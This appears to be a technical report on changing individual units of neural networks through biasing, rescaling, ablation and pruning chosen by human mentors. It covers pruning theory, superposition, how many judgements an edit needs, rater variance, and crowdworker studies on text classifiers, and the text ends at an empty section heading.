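# Activation Biasing and Neuron Pruning Guided by Human Judgement: Effects on Model Behaviour and Generalisation

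## What it means to bias, rescale or remove a unit on human advice

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple computing units. Training on examples sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects the next. When a trained network behaves badly, developers usually gather more examples or ask people to rate its outputs, and then train it further. Activation biasing and neuron pruning instead change particular units directly, giving them more influence, less influence or no influence. When human judgement guides these changes, a person, here called the mentor, first says what is wrong with an output or which units should not matter.

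Suppose a bird classifier contains a unit that responds to lakes. A person can see that a lake is not part of a bird, so removing the unit should correct the classifier without further data collection. But the unit may also serve other functions, and the person may have misinterpreted it.

### Four edits to one unit

The general word for a single computing element is a unit; in language models most people say neuron. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey, apply the word to any single number that a component of a network outputs. By that count, one layer of the base version of BERT, a language model, has 768 of them. A simple unit computes

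a = relu(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs to the unit and w is the list of its weights. The product w·x multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b is the unit's bias, and relu turns any negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result a is the unit's activation. The next layer multiplies a by an outgoing weight and adds the product to what the other units contribute.

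Suppose a unit's outgoing weight is 0.5, and the sum w·x + b is 2 for one input and 0.5 for another. The unit then contributes 1 for the first input and 0.25 for the second. If a mentor decides that the unit should count for less, the person making the edit can reduce its contribution in several ways.

| Edit | Contribution when the sum is 2 | Contribution when the sum is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 |
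| Add an offset d = −1 to the sum | 0.5 | 0 |
| Multiply the activation by s = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Replace the activation with zero | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the activation with its mean over the two inputs (1.25) | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Delete the unit | 0 | 0 |

Activation biasing adds an offset, and rescaling multiplies by a constant. Both edits halve the unit's contribution on the first input, so that input alone can't distinguish them. On the second input, the offset silences the unit, while rescaling still only halves its contribution. The offset raises the unit's threshold, so any sum of 1 or less now yields nothing, but it has little effect on large sums. At a sum of 10, the contribution falls from 5 to 4.5 under the offset and to 2.5 under rescaling. A mentor who says a unit should "count for less" could therefore mean either edit. The offset suits a mentor worried about faint, accidental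 responses, and rescaling suits one worried about a unit that dominates the answer.

An offset can also be positive. A unit whose sum is −0.5 has an activation of 0, which no multiplier can change, but adding 1 to the sum raises the activation to 0.5. The effect also depends on whether the offset is added before or after the relu step. Subtracting 1 from an activation of 0.5 after relu gives −0.5, a value this unit could never produce by itself. Much of the work on language models adds offsets directly to the activations of a whole layer at once. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, call such a list of offsets a steering vector.

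Ablation replaces an activation with a fixed value, and the choice of value matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. A relu unit at least outputs zero whenever its sum is negative, but other units have no such default. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi describe a neuron that Bau and colleagues found in a translation system in 2019, with positive activations for present-tense verbs and negative ones for past-tense verbs. Zero lies between the two meanings, so setting this neuron to zero does not simply switch it off. Bau and colleagues changed the values of such neurons to move translations from the present tense into the past.

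The usual alternative to setting a unit's activation to zero is replacing it with its mean over a chosen set of inputs. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this deletes information that varies across those inputs, preserves what is constant, and keeps the network closer to its usual activations. In the table, mean ablation makes the unit contribute the same amount on both inputs. This raises its contribution on the second input from 0.25 to 0.625, even if the mentor wanted to reduce the unit's influence.

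Pruning permanently deletes a unit. In *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), this means removing the unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. The network's output immediately after pruning is the same as under zero ablation, but an engineer can restore an ablated unit by lifting the edit, whereas a pruned unit has no weights left for later training to change. The paper's algorithm temporarily removes neurons one at a time and records how each removal affects the network's error. After a fixed number of trials, it prunes the neurons whose removal appeared least harmful. The algorithm involves no human judgement. Human-guided pruning uses a mentor's opinion in place of the measured error.

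### From an opinion to an edit

The procedure has five steps. A developer shows the mentor something about the network, the mentor gives a judgement, some rule turns the judgement into a choice of units, the developer edits those units, and the developer tests the result. The developer may then stop or repeat the steps.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, found a similar cycle of explanation, feedback and update in 15 studies of language-processing systems, the oldest from 2009. The early systems sorted e-mail and other texts with Naive Bayes classifiers, which keep a separate weight for each word. Kulesza and colleagues could therefore show people a bar chart of word importance and let them drag the bars, which directly changed the model's parameters. This did not work for deep networks, because their weights do not correspond to words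 or to anything else a lay person could name. Most later studies instead used the feedback to change the training data. In a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, crowdworkers looked at ten predictions and marked words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training texts and retrained the classifier, which generalised better after each of three rounds.

Even with the bar chart, choosing the size of the correction was a problem. In 2020, Smith-Renner and colleagues used people's feedback on a word to raise its weight by 20% for the class it supported and cut it by 20% for the opposite class. The results were good, but the survey finds no clear reason for choosing 20%. It also reports evidence that lay people are poor at correcting such weights numerically. A mentor's "yes" or "no" gives the direction of a correction but not the values of d and s.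 That may be part of the appeal of removing a unit, which needs no number, although removal is also the harshest edit and the most likely to remove something useful.

The mentor can be a developer or, after release, an ordinary user, though a classifier of medical records may need doctors. In four of the 15 studies, a program simulated the person. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni accept simulation as a cheap way to test the method but warn that real feedback is noisier. They also repeat a caution that, in every version of the cycle, corrections that each improve an individual prediction can together make the model worse overall. They recommend showing the person the overall results after every adjustment and letting them undo it, which is easy with an offset or a multiplier but hard after a deletion.

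No established method is called activation biasing and neuron pruning guided by human judgement. The closest descriptions of the whole idea are informal and untested. One forum sketch would assign groups of neurons to concepts such as truth or deception, then add a bias term to their sums to promote or penalise behaviour. Another has human reviewers act as ethical mentors who answer an AI system's questions, but does not involve editing units.

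### Judging a unit and judging an output

A mentor can give advice in two ways, which are prone to different errors. The mentor can look at what a unit responds to and say whether it should influence the model's output, or judge an output and leave a procedure to work out which units to change.

*Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (Lee, Payani and Chau, 2024) presents CRAYON, the closest existing example of pruning units by human judgement. The researchers edited the last layer before the output in image classifiers. For each unit, they found the three training images that activated it most and cropped out the responsible patch of each. Crowdworkers answered one yes-or-no question about each patch, such as whether the highlighted area was on the bird's body in a bird classifier. If most of a unit's patches received "no", the researchers pruned the unit,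 and after pruning they retrained the final set of weights. This removed 1,034 units from the bird classifier. For text models, *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) also collected feedback on a model's components instead of its individual predictions. It is the only one of the 15 studies in the later survey that asked people about learned internal features.

The workers in the bird experiment did not have to know anything about neural networks, which is an advantage. But whoever wrote their question already knew that the background was the likely source of error, and the question gave workers no way to object to a unit that responded to, say, the wrong part of the bird. The workers also judged only what excites a unit. Sajjad and colleagues note that finding out which concept a neuron has learned does not by itself reveal how much the neuron matters to the model's predictions.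 They add that inspection by eye is subjective and takes too much human effort to cover an entire network.

Judging a model's outputs avoids most of the difficulty of judging its units. Anyone who can read an answer can say whether they like it, and the verdict concerns the behaviour that people actually meet. However, the verdict doesn't identify which units caused a bad answer. A procedure can ablate units one by one and watch for a change, but units often act in groups, and an exact search would have to try every combination, of which there are more than a billion for just thirty units. Practical methods approximate this search, so an accurate verdict on an output can still lead to an edit to the wrong units. The verdict may also reflect the mentor's tastes. A unit that responds to lakes is irrelevant to birds whether or not the mentor enjoys lakes, but an answer may please the mentor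 merely because it is flattering or well laid out. An edit chosen to produce more such answers will build that preference into the model.

The best-known use of output judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model's weights without anyone choosing units to edit. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences among its answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they let the language model generate new answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training program adjusts each weight using a gradient, which measures how the objective would change if that weight moved slightly. Lambert treats RLHF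 today as one part of a longer sequence of training stages, which also includes training on worked examples and on tasks with answers that a program can check.

RLHF can leave most of a model's stored weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning or direct training on preferences, and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the stored weights had stayed the same. In a model with 8 billion weights trained directly on preferences, 81.4% did not change, which leaves about 1.5 billion that did, spread over nearly all of its weight matrices. The share that stayed the same may partly reflect how the weights are stored. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026)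 found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but the number format in which the model computes rounds away any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. They used rewards from an automatic checker, not from people, though the rounding should work the same way for either. A unit edit changes only one thing, but it differs from RLHF less in its small size than in the fact that somebody can point to what changed and say why.

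### Units with several meanings

That advantage depends on the unit having a single identifiable meaning, and many units, called polysemantic, have more than one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, fragments of programming code and proper names, depending on the context. A mentor who saw only the city names and had the neuron removed would unknowingly damage the handling of dates and code. This weakness is inherent in CRAYON's procedure, because its three patches show only a unit's strongest responses.

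Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as the hypothesis that networks represent more features (properties of the input) than they have dimensions, so features must share units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that polysemantic units also arise in models with spare capacity, because the directions that represent features need not align with units.

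Suppose two units, whose activations can be negative, represent two features. Feature A sets the units to (1, 1), and feature B sets them to (1, −1). A later layer can read A as half the sum of the two activations and B as half the first minus the second, without interference between them. If the first unit is pruned and the input contains only feature A, the activations become (0, 1). The reading for A drops from 1 to 0.5, and the reading for B, which should be 0, becomes −0.5. Pruning the unit removes neither feature cleanly and creates a false signal for B.

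Researchers have responded by letting the mentor judge features instead of single units. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features from a very long list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that such methods have recovered millions of features, that many are much closer to having a single meaning than neurons are, and that intervening on some of them has been shown to affect behaviour. Editing a feature usually changes many units at once, each by a different amount.

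### Testing on data that differ from the training data

Whatever the mentor judged, the procedure ends with a test, and an ordinary test can miss the fault that prompted the edit. Waterbirds, one of the image collections in the CRAYON experiments, is an example. Its training set has 1,057 waterbirds against water and 3,498 landbirds against land, but only 56 waterbirds against land and 184 landbirds against water. The background is a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the right answer in these data but not in general. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images, and about as often on new images with the same mixture. The collection's own test set places half of each kind of bird against each background, so the same classifier would be right half the time. Researchers call this a shifted test set because it differs from the training data in a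 known way. Removing a classifier's lake units on a mentor's advice may well lower its accuracy on images with the training mixture, since the lakes were helping. Any gain will show up on images where the bird and background don't match, such as a duck in a forest.

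## What theory predicts about removing units and learning from few judgements

Two calculations can indicate how an edit to a network is likely to turn out before anyone makes it. The first uses calculus to estimate how much the rest of the network depends on a unit. The second uses statistics to work out how many human judgements a developer needs before trusting a choice among many possible edits. The worked examples below are this report's own calculations with invented values, not findings from the literature.

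### Estimating the damage in advance

Because testing every removal is slow, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, predicted the effect of a removal from the slope and curvature of the loss, the error measure that training reduces. They worked with individual weights, but the same expansion applies to activations. If an edit changes the activation of unit i by δᵢ, the loss L changes by approximately

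ΔL ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to unit i's activation, and the curvature hᵢᵢ is the rate at which that slope changes as the activation changes. For two different units, hᵢⱼ measures how much a change in unit j's activation alters the slope for unit i. Together, the h values form the Hessian matrix. The formula covers all the edits described so far. Adding an offset d after the relu gives δ = d, rescaling by s gives δ = (s − 1)a, and zeroing gives δ = −a. Activations differ between inputs, so the result is calculated for each input and then averaged.

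To simplify the calculation, Le Cun and colleagues assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the slopes are zero, and treated the loss as a parabola around it. They also dropped every hᵢⱼ between different parameters, because the Hessian of their network of about 2,600 parameters had 6.5 million entries. This leaves ½hu² for a parameter u with curvature h, which they called its saliency. A parameter of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.2, and a parameter of 0.5 with a curvature of 4 has a saliency of 0.5, so the smaller parameter matters more.

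On a network that recognised handwritten digits, deleting parameters in order of saliency, lowest first, raised the error much less than deleting the smallest parameters first. The sum of the saliencies predicted the increase well for about the first 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the parameters, and then underestimated it. With retraining, the network could lose about 1,500 parameters with almost no change in its error on training or test data.

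The same researchers also used saliency to guide pruning by hand. They plotted the saliencies of an earlier digit network with 10,000 parameters, were surprised to find that large groups of parameters were expendable, and removed the entire second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The mean squared error rose tenfold on the training set but only by 50% on the test set, and the network misclassified a smaller share of test digits. People chose what to prune here, but they based the choice on saliencies and not on what the units responded to.

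In the paper's argument, a network with too many weights for its training data will fit accidental patterns in those data, so removing parts that contribute little should improve generalisation. A mentor who removes a bird classifier's lake unit, by contrast, deliberately raises the training loss. Lakes help on most of the Waterbirds training images, so the unit could have a high saliency there, and an automatic method would then keep it.

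To predict what the mentor cares about, L has to measure something other than the training loss, such as the error on a shifted test set or the share of answers the mentor rejects. Training did not minimise that quantity, so its slope is usually not zero and removing a unit can lower it. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), which applies the expansion to language models, warns that the slope may not be zero in practice even for the training loss.

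Where the approximation holds, a mentor who is unsure about a unit does better to weaken it than to remove it, because the slope term is proportional to δ and the curvature term to δ². Suppose that removing the unit would improve the mentor's objective by 1, mostly through the slope, and raise the ordinary loss by 1, entirely through curvature. Halving the unit's activation would instead improve the objective by about 0.5 and raise the loss by 0.25.

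The damage from removing a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activation. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) derives the least damaging constant. If the slopes are zero and the curvature is the same for every input, this constant is the unit's mean activation, and the expected damage is half the curvature times the variance of the activation. Replacing the activation with zero instead does damage equal to half the curvature times the average squared activation. For the unit with activations of 2 and 0.5 in the earlier table, the variance is 0.5625 and the average square is 2.125, so zeroing does nearly four times as much damage as using the mean.

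Fixing a unit at a constant is the same as pruning it and adding a bias. If you delete the unit and add the constant times its outgoing weight, here 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, to the sum in the next layer, the output is the same as under mean ablation.

Asiaee also shows why activation size is a poor guide to a unit's importance. Multiplying a ReLU unit's activations by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but makes the variance of the activations 100 times larger. When Asiaee randomly rescaled the units of trained image classifiers in this way, the sets of units selected by variance overlapped about as much as random sets would.

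### Units that cover for each other

Dropping the cross terms hᵢⱼ means assuming that the increase in loss from removing a group of units is the sum of the increases from removing each unit alone. Suppose two units each output 1, the next layer adds them, and the correct total is 2, with a loss of ½(a₁ + a₂ − 2)². Removing one unit raises the loss by 0.5. The diagonal version of the formula, which keeps only the terms hᵢᵢ, predicts an increase of 1 for removing both. The full formula gives 2, which is correct. With ten such units and a correct total of 10, the diagonal version predicts an increase of 5 for removing all ten, while the true increase is 50.

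Ignoring the cross terms can also overestimate the effect of removing units together. If the next layer subtracts one unit from the other and the correct answer is 0, removing either unit raises the loss by 0.5, but removing both leaves it unchanged. A group of n units has n diagonal terms and n(n − 1) cross terms, so the number of neglected terms grows quickly with the size of the group. Le Cun and colleagues gave this as one reason why their predictions failed after about 800 deletions.

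Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the Hessian's cross terms. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, gives a weight w the score w²/(2[H⁻¹]), where [H⁻¹] is that weight's diagonal entry in the inverse Hessian. It also calculates how the remaining weights should change to compensate for the weight's removal. In every problem they examined, many cross terms were about as large as the diagonal ones.

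Hassibi and Stork's clearest case was a network with nine weights that had learned XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The diagonal method deleted a weight the network needed, and no amount of retraining let it relearn the function. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and adjusted the other eight, and the network made no errors. On the MONK's problems, three benchmark tasks based on logical rules, it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with the same accuracy on training and test data. In a network that pronounces written English, they cut 5,546 weights to 1,560, retraining once during the process, and the test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701.

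Units interact in the same way. Asiaee took random blocks of 32 units from a small image classifier and compared the size of the Hessian's off-diagonal part with the size of the whole. The ratio averaged 0.849, where 0 would mean no interaction. With a ratio this high, the diagonal estimate could be far off, but the actual error also depends on which units the edit changes. Recomputing the scores as units were removed helped. Each test swapped some activations between inputs, and with half the units gone, the smaller network agreed with the original in 61.4% of tests, compared with 58.4% without recomputing.

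Even the full formula can miss a redundancy. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a small network. Two units each output 1, and the next layer's output rises with their total until the total reaches 1, then stays constant. Removing either unit leaves a total of 1 and doesn't change the output, but removing both reduces the output to 0. At the starting total of 2, a small change in either unit has no effect, so every slope and curvature is zero, and both versions of the formula predict that removing the pair will have no effect. A developer who ablates the units one at a time will also conclude that neither is needed.

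The formula is accurate only for small changes. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning methods, says the Hessian must stay constant along the path of the edit, and suggests pruning gradually or recalculating along the way. The problem remains even when few weights are edited. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that two weights with small individual scores may have a large joint effect, and that two with large scores may be partly redundant.

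A mentor's list of approved removals therefore needs testing as a whole. If the developer removes one unit of the saturated pair and leaves it out while testing the other, the test will show how much the second removal harms performance. Redundancy can also mislead the mentor. If two units respond to lakes and either is enough to sway the answer, removing only one will make it seem that lakes never mattered. Experiments on language models have since measured both this kind of redundancy and compensation by later layers.

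Retraining after a removal makes the mentor's contribution even harder to see. Asiaee removed three quarters of the intermediate units in the last block of a small image model and then trained it further. Removing units at random gave 85.30% accuracy, compared with 84.62% before pruning and between 84.62% and 85.16% for five deliberate methods. Each figure comes from a single run, so the order means little. But a network's recovery after retraining is not evidence that the right units were removed, so a fair test of a mentor needs a comparison with random removals.

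### Features that share units

Removing a unit also causes side effects when the unit responds to several features. The earlier example divided two features evenly between two units, but a mentor is more likely to act on a unit that seems to represent mainly one feature. Suppose feature A sets the two units to (0.8, 0.6) and feature B sets them to (−0.6, 0.8). A later layer reads each feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's pattern and summing the products. When only A is present, the reading of A is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and the reading of B is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

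Now suppose the mentor sees that the first unit responds mostly to A and has it zeroed. The activations become (0, 0.6), so the reading of A falls to 0.36 and the reading of B rises to 0.48. More than a third of the unwanted feature remains, and the reading of B, which is absent, is now higher than that of A, which is present. For inputs that contain only B, the reading of B also drops from 1 to 0.64, and a false reading of 0.48 appears for A.

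A better edit subtracts A's whole pattern, (0.8, 0.6), in proportion to how strongly A is present. This removes A and leaves B unchanged because the two patterns are at right angles, which is one argument for editing directions across a layer instead of single units. But a layer of 1,000 units can have at most 1,000 patterns at right angles to one another. Under superposition, a network represents more features than that, so some of their patterns are not at right angles.

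Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do this and explained when. They trained a network to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx
x′ = relu(Wᵀh + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the table W is the direction that represents feature i. Representing another feature lowers the loss, but any two features whose directions are not at right angles interfere, which raises the loss by an amount that grows with (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)². Without the relu, the interference always outweighs the benefit, so the network never represents more features than it has dimensions. The relu, together with a negative bias, reduces interference by turning small false readings into zero. Interference is also less frequent when features are rare, because they seldom occur together.

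When the network had two dimensions to represent five features, the result depended on how often the features occurred. When all five were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90% of inputs, it represented all five in a pentagon.

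When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, subtracting one feature's pattern also affects others. For example, if three features share two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees, deleting the direction of one lowers the readings of the other two from 1 to 0.75. In large layers, the effect on each feature can be small because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, many more features can be affected.

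Elhage and colleagues also studied how individual units represent features. In a network with ten features and five ReLU units, each unit represented one feature as long as the features were common. When each feature occurred in only 5% to 8% of inputs, every unit represented several. In a larger network that computed absolute values, many units gave a large weight to one main feature and smaller weights to others. The main feature causes almost all of such a unit's strongest activations, and the others appear only among the weaker ones, so a mentor who saw only CRAYON's three patches would miss them.

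Features that share units tend to be rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* draws the same conclusion and adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. If so, most of the hidden damage from removing a unit occurs in cases that ordinary test sets rarely include.

It is less certain how well this describes large models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that language models represent far more features than they have dimensions. Under this condition, the loss in its toy model is inversely proportional to the network's width. The corresponding exponent fitted to openly available language models was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* replies that the supporting measurements of interference come from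 the part of the model that converts activations into words, and do not identify the cause of the trend in the rest of the network. Spillover still occurs wherever features share units, but its size in a particular model has to be measured by experiment.

### How many judgements a choice requires

Choosing an edit based on human judgements is a form of learning from data, so it risks overfitting to chance. Suppose 1,000 candidate edits make no difference, and people approve half of all outputs whatever the edit. If each edit receives 20 judgements, about 21 of these edits will still receive at least 15 approvals. A developer who picks the edit with the most approvals will probably pick one of them.

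A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of judgements that guards against this. If k independent judgements score an edit between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is more than ε away from the edit's true value is at most 2exp(−2kε²). With H candidate edits, the chance that any of the averages is that far off is at most H times as large. Setting this equal to a tolerated risk δ (here a probability, not a change in activation) shows that, with probability 1 − δ, all the averages lie within

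ε = √(ln(2H/δ) / 2k)

of their true values. For an error of 0.1 and a risk of 5%, the requirement is k = 50 × ln(40H).

| Candidate edits | H | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| One edit, fixed in advance | 1 | 185 |
| Removing any subset of 30 units | about 1.07 billion | about 1,225 |
| Removing any 10 of 458,752 neurons | about 10⁵⁰ | about 5,950 |

The last row corresponds to a language model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. The number of judgements required grows with the logarithm of H, so doubling the number of candidates adds only about 35 judgements. Halving the error takes four times as many. Because the averages for the chosen edit and the best edit can each be off by 0.1, the chosen edit may be as much as 0.2 worse than the best one available. Getting within 0.1 of the best subset of 30 units would take about 4,900 judgements.

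These figures count judgements per edit. They are also the total when people label inputs, because one label, such as "waterbird" for a photograph, can score every edited version of a classifier. But a rating of a paragraph written by an edited language model applies only to that edit, so comparing 1,000 edits takes 530 ratings for each, or 530,000 in total. Developers can use a reward model instead of collecting this many ratings, but the reward model's mistakes then affect which edit they choose.

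Far fewer judgements may be enough in practice, because all of these are worst-case figures. The inequality allows for scores that vary as widely as possible, but an edit that changes only 2% of a model's outputs can't move the average score by more than 0.02. The inequality also counts every edit as a separate chance of error, although two edits that share nine of their ten neurons will usually behave almost alike.

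Judging units by inspection also narrows the choice before anyone rates an output. If a mentor looks through the 458,752 neurons and shortlists 30, choosing among subsets requires about 1,225 judgements instead of about 5,950. If the mentor names one exact edit, 185 judgements are enough to check it. These lower numbers apply only if the mentor drew up the list without looking at those same ratings. A shortlist can also leave out the units that matter, and collecting more ratings won't correct that.

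In another respect the figures are too optimistic, because the guarantee covers only inputs like the ones that people judged. Among 185 photographs with the Waterbirds training mixture, about nine would show a bird against the wrong background. Estimating accuracy on those birds to within 0.1 takes 185 such photographs, so about 3,700 would have to be collected in total. Deliberately gathering mismatched photographs takes much less work, but someone first has to suspect that the background affects the model's answers.

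### Noise and the mentor's own taste

The calculation also requires independent judgements, and a hundred ratings from one mentor are not independent evidence about what people in general would say. A rating can differ from the consensus because the mentor was careless that day or always prefers, say, longer answers. More ratings from the same mentor average out the errors from carelessness but not the effect of the preference.

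Let σₘ² be the variance between mentors' lasting preferences and σₑ² the variance of the noise in single ratings. If r mentors give n ratings each, the variance of the overall average is

σₘ²/r + σₑ²/(rn)

If σₘ² = 1 and σₑ² = 4, noise is the larger source of variance in any single rating. The average of a hundred ratings from one mentor has a variance of 1 + 0.04 = 1.04. With ten ratings from each of ten mentors, the variance is 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.14, and with one rating from each of a hundred mentors it is 0.05. Since a single rating has a variance of 5, a hundred ratings from one mentor carry about as much information as five ratings from five different people. More ratings from the same mentor would never bring the variance below 1. If the 185 judgements in the table all come from one mentor, their average is an accurate estimate of only that mentor's opinion.

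For a fixed number of ratings, more mentors are always better, and the only reason to use fewer is the cost of recruiting them. If finding and briefing a mentor costs as much as 25 ratings, the best use of a budget under these values is to collect ten ratings from each mentor. The best number of ratings per mentor would be higher when the mentors are doctors.

The formula assumes that preferences vary randomly between mentors, so they cancel out in a large group. A preference that the whole group shares does not cancel. If all the mentors overvalue confident answers, the average over a thousand of them still contains the full error, and the ratings agree so well that nothing looks wrong. Only evidence from outside the group can reveal the error, such as answers that someone can check or held-out raters with a different background. Researchers have measured how much raters differ and how much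 models adapt to particular raters.

The size of σₘ² depends on the question mentors answer. It is close to zero when they judge whether a patch lies on a bird's body, so a few careful people can supply most of the judgements. It is larger when they judge whether an answer is helpful or kind, and the number of mentors then limits what an edit can learn.

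## User studies in which participants chose what to remove

Shared taste matters little when a question has a factual answer, and the questions in two studies came close to having one. In FIND, crowdworkers judged the hidden features of text classifiers. In a later study, machine-learning practitioners and researchers pruned concepts from image classifiers. The participants had not built the networks, and the study teams made each feature readable before asking about it. Both studies predate today's large language models.

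### Crowdworkers and word clouds

The classifiers in FIND were convolutional networks, which slide small detectors along a text. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues gave each classifier 30 detectors, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. A detector scores every phrase in a document and passes on only its highest score. The document thus becomes a list f of 30 numbers, each the activation of one unit, and the researchers call these the features. The final layer turns them into a probability for each class:

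p = softmax(Wf + b)

W holds one weight for each class-feature pair, b holds one bias per class, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

Each feature's value comes from a single phrase, so its behaviour is easy to display. For each feature, the researchers made a word cloud of the phrases it had picked out of the training texts, with larger type for higher activations. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked at each cloud and said which class it suggested. A feature could fail because its phrases were irrelevant or because the model used them for the wrong class. For example, some workers read one cloud as praise, while the classifier counted it towards negative reviews.

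To disable the rejected features, the researchers added a mask Q of the same shape as W:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

The symbol ⊙ means each weight is multiplied by the matching entry of Q, which starts at one. Setting column i to zero cancels feature i's contribution to every class. The researchers then froze the detectors and trained W and b further on the original training texts. They repeated everything on three separately trained copies of each classifier and averaged the results.

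The first experiment tested whether workers could tell good features from bad ones. The researchers limited the training data to 500 restaurant reviews from Yelp and 100 Amazon reviews from four product categories, so that some features would reflect accidents in the data. They ranked the 30 features by the workers' average ratings, split them into three groups of ten, and disabled different groups. The scores below are macro F1, an average over classes that penalises both missed and false labels and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

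| Features disabled | Yelp | Amazon products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten rated highest | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten rated lowest | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| Highest and middle | 0.599 | 0.556 |

On both datasets, removing features did more damage the higher the workers had rated them. The evidence that removing the worst features helps is much weaker. The gain on Yelp was 0.011, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.04 across the three copies, and the score on Amazon products fell slightly.

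The ratings also failed on a second type of network, the bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions. On Yelp, disabling the ten features that workers rated highest lowered the score only from 0.799 to 0.798, while disabling the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. Each feature needed two word clouds because features in this network can be negative as well as positive, and the researchers suspect that the clouds misrepresented them. Redundancy may also have contributed, since disabling 20 of the 30 features lowered the Yelp score by less than 0.04.

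### When the crowd made the bias worse

The second experiment used two classifiers with a known gender bias. One classified people as surgeons or nurses from short biographies, and it often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. The other detected abusive language and tended to flag harmless texts about women. For each feature, workers chose one of the two classes or answered "it could be either". The researchers told them not to treat gender words as evidence for either class, and disabled a feature unless the majority chose the class that the model used it for.

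The researchers measured bias by comparing the classifier's error rates on texts mentioning men and texts mentioning women with its overall error rates. For false positives, they added the absolute differences between each group's rate and the overall rate. If the overall rate were 10%, with 5% for texts mentioning men and 20% for texts mentioning women, the measured bias would be 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. They did the same for false negatives.

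| Classifier | Who chose | Features disabled | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | Nobody | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Crowdworkers | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Surgeon or nurse | One annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive or not | Nobody | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive or not | Crowdworkers | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
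| Abusive or not | One annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

The workers' choices reduced the bias of the occupation classifier considerably but increased that of the abuse detector. For the detector, the workers had kept features that responded to abusive phrases about women, such as "these girls are terrible". This was a reasonable answer to the question they were given, because such phrases do suggest abuse. But these features combined abuse with gender, and the workers could only answer yes or no to each feature as a whole. With 12 other features removed, the detector may also have relied more on those that remained.

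The researchers then asked one annotator to disable every feature whose main phrases mentioned gender, even if they also mentioned surgery or abuse. This reduced both gaps for both classifiers but lowered the abuse detector's macro F1 by 0.040. When the researchers tested the abuse detector on a separate collection of Wikipedia comments, the crowd's choices again increased the bias. The stricter rule left the false-positive gap there close to its original value and reduced only the other gap.

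The annotator mostly applied a stricter rule that the researchers had written after examining the features the crowd kept, so the annotator's better results do not show that one careful person outperforms ten workers. Someone also had to decide that equal error rates were worth a less accurate abuse detector, and the workers were never asked to make that choice.

### New texts and the effect of fine-tuning

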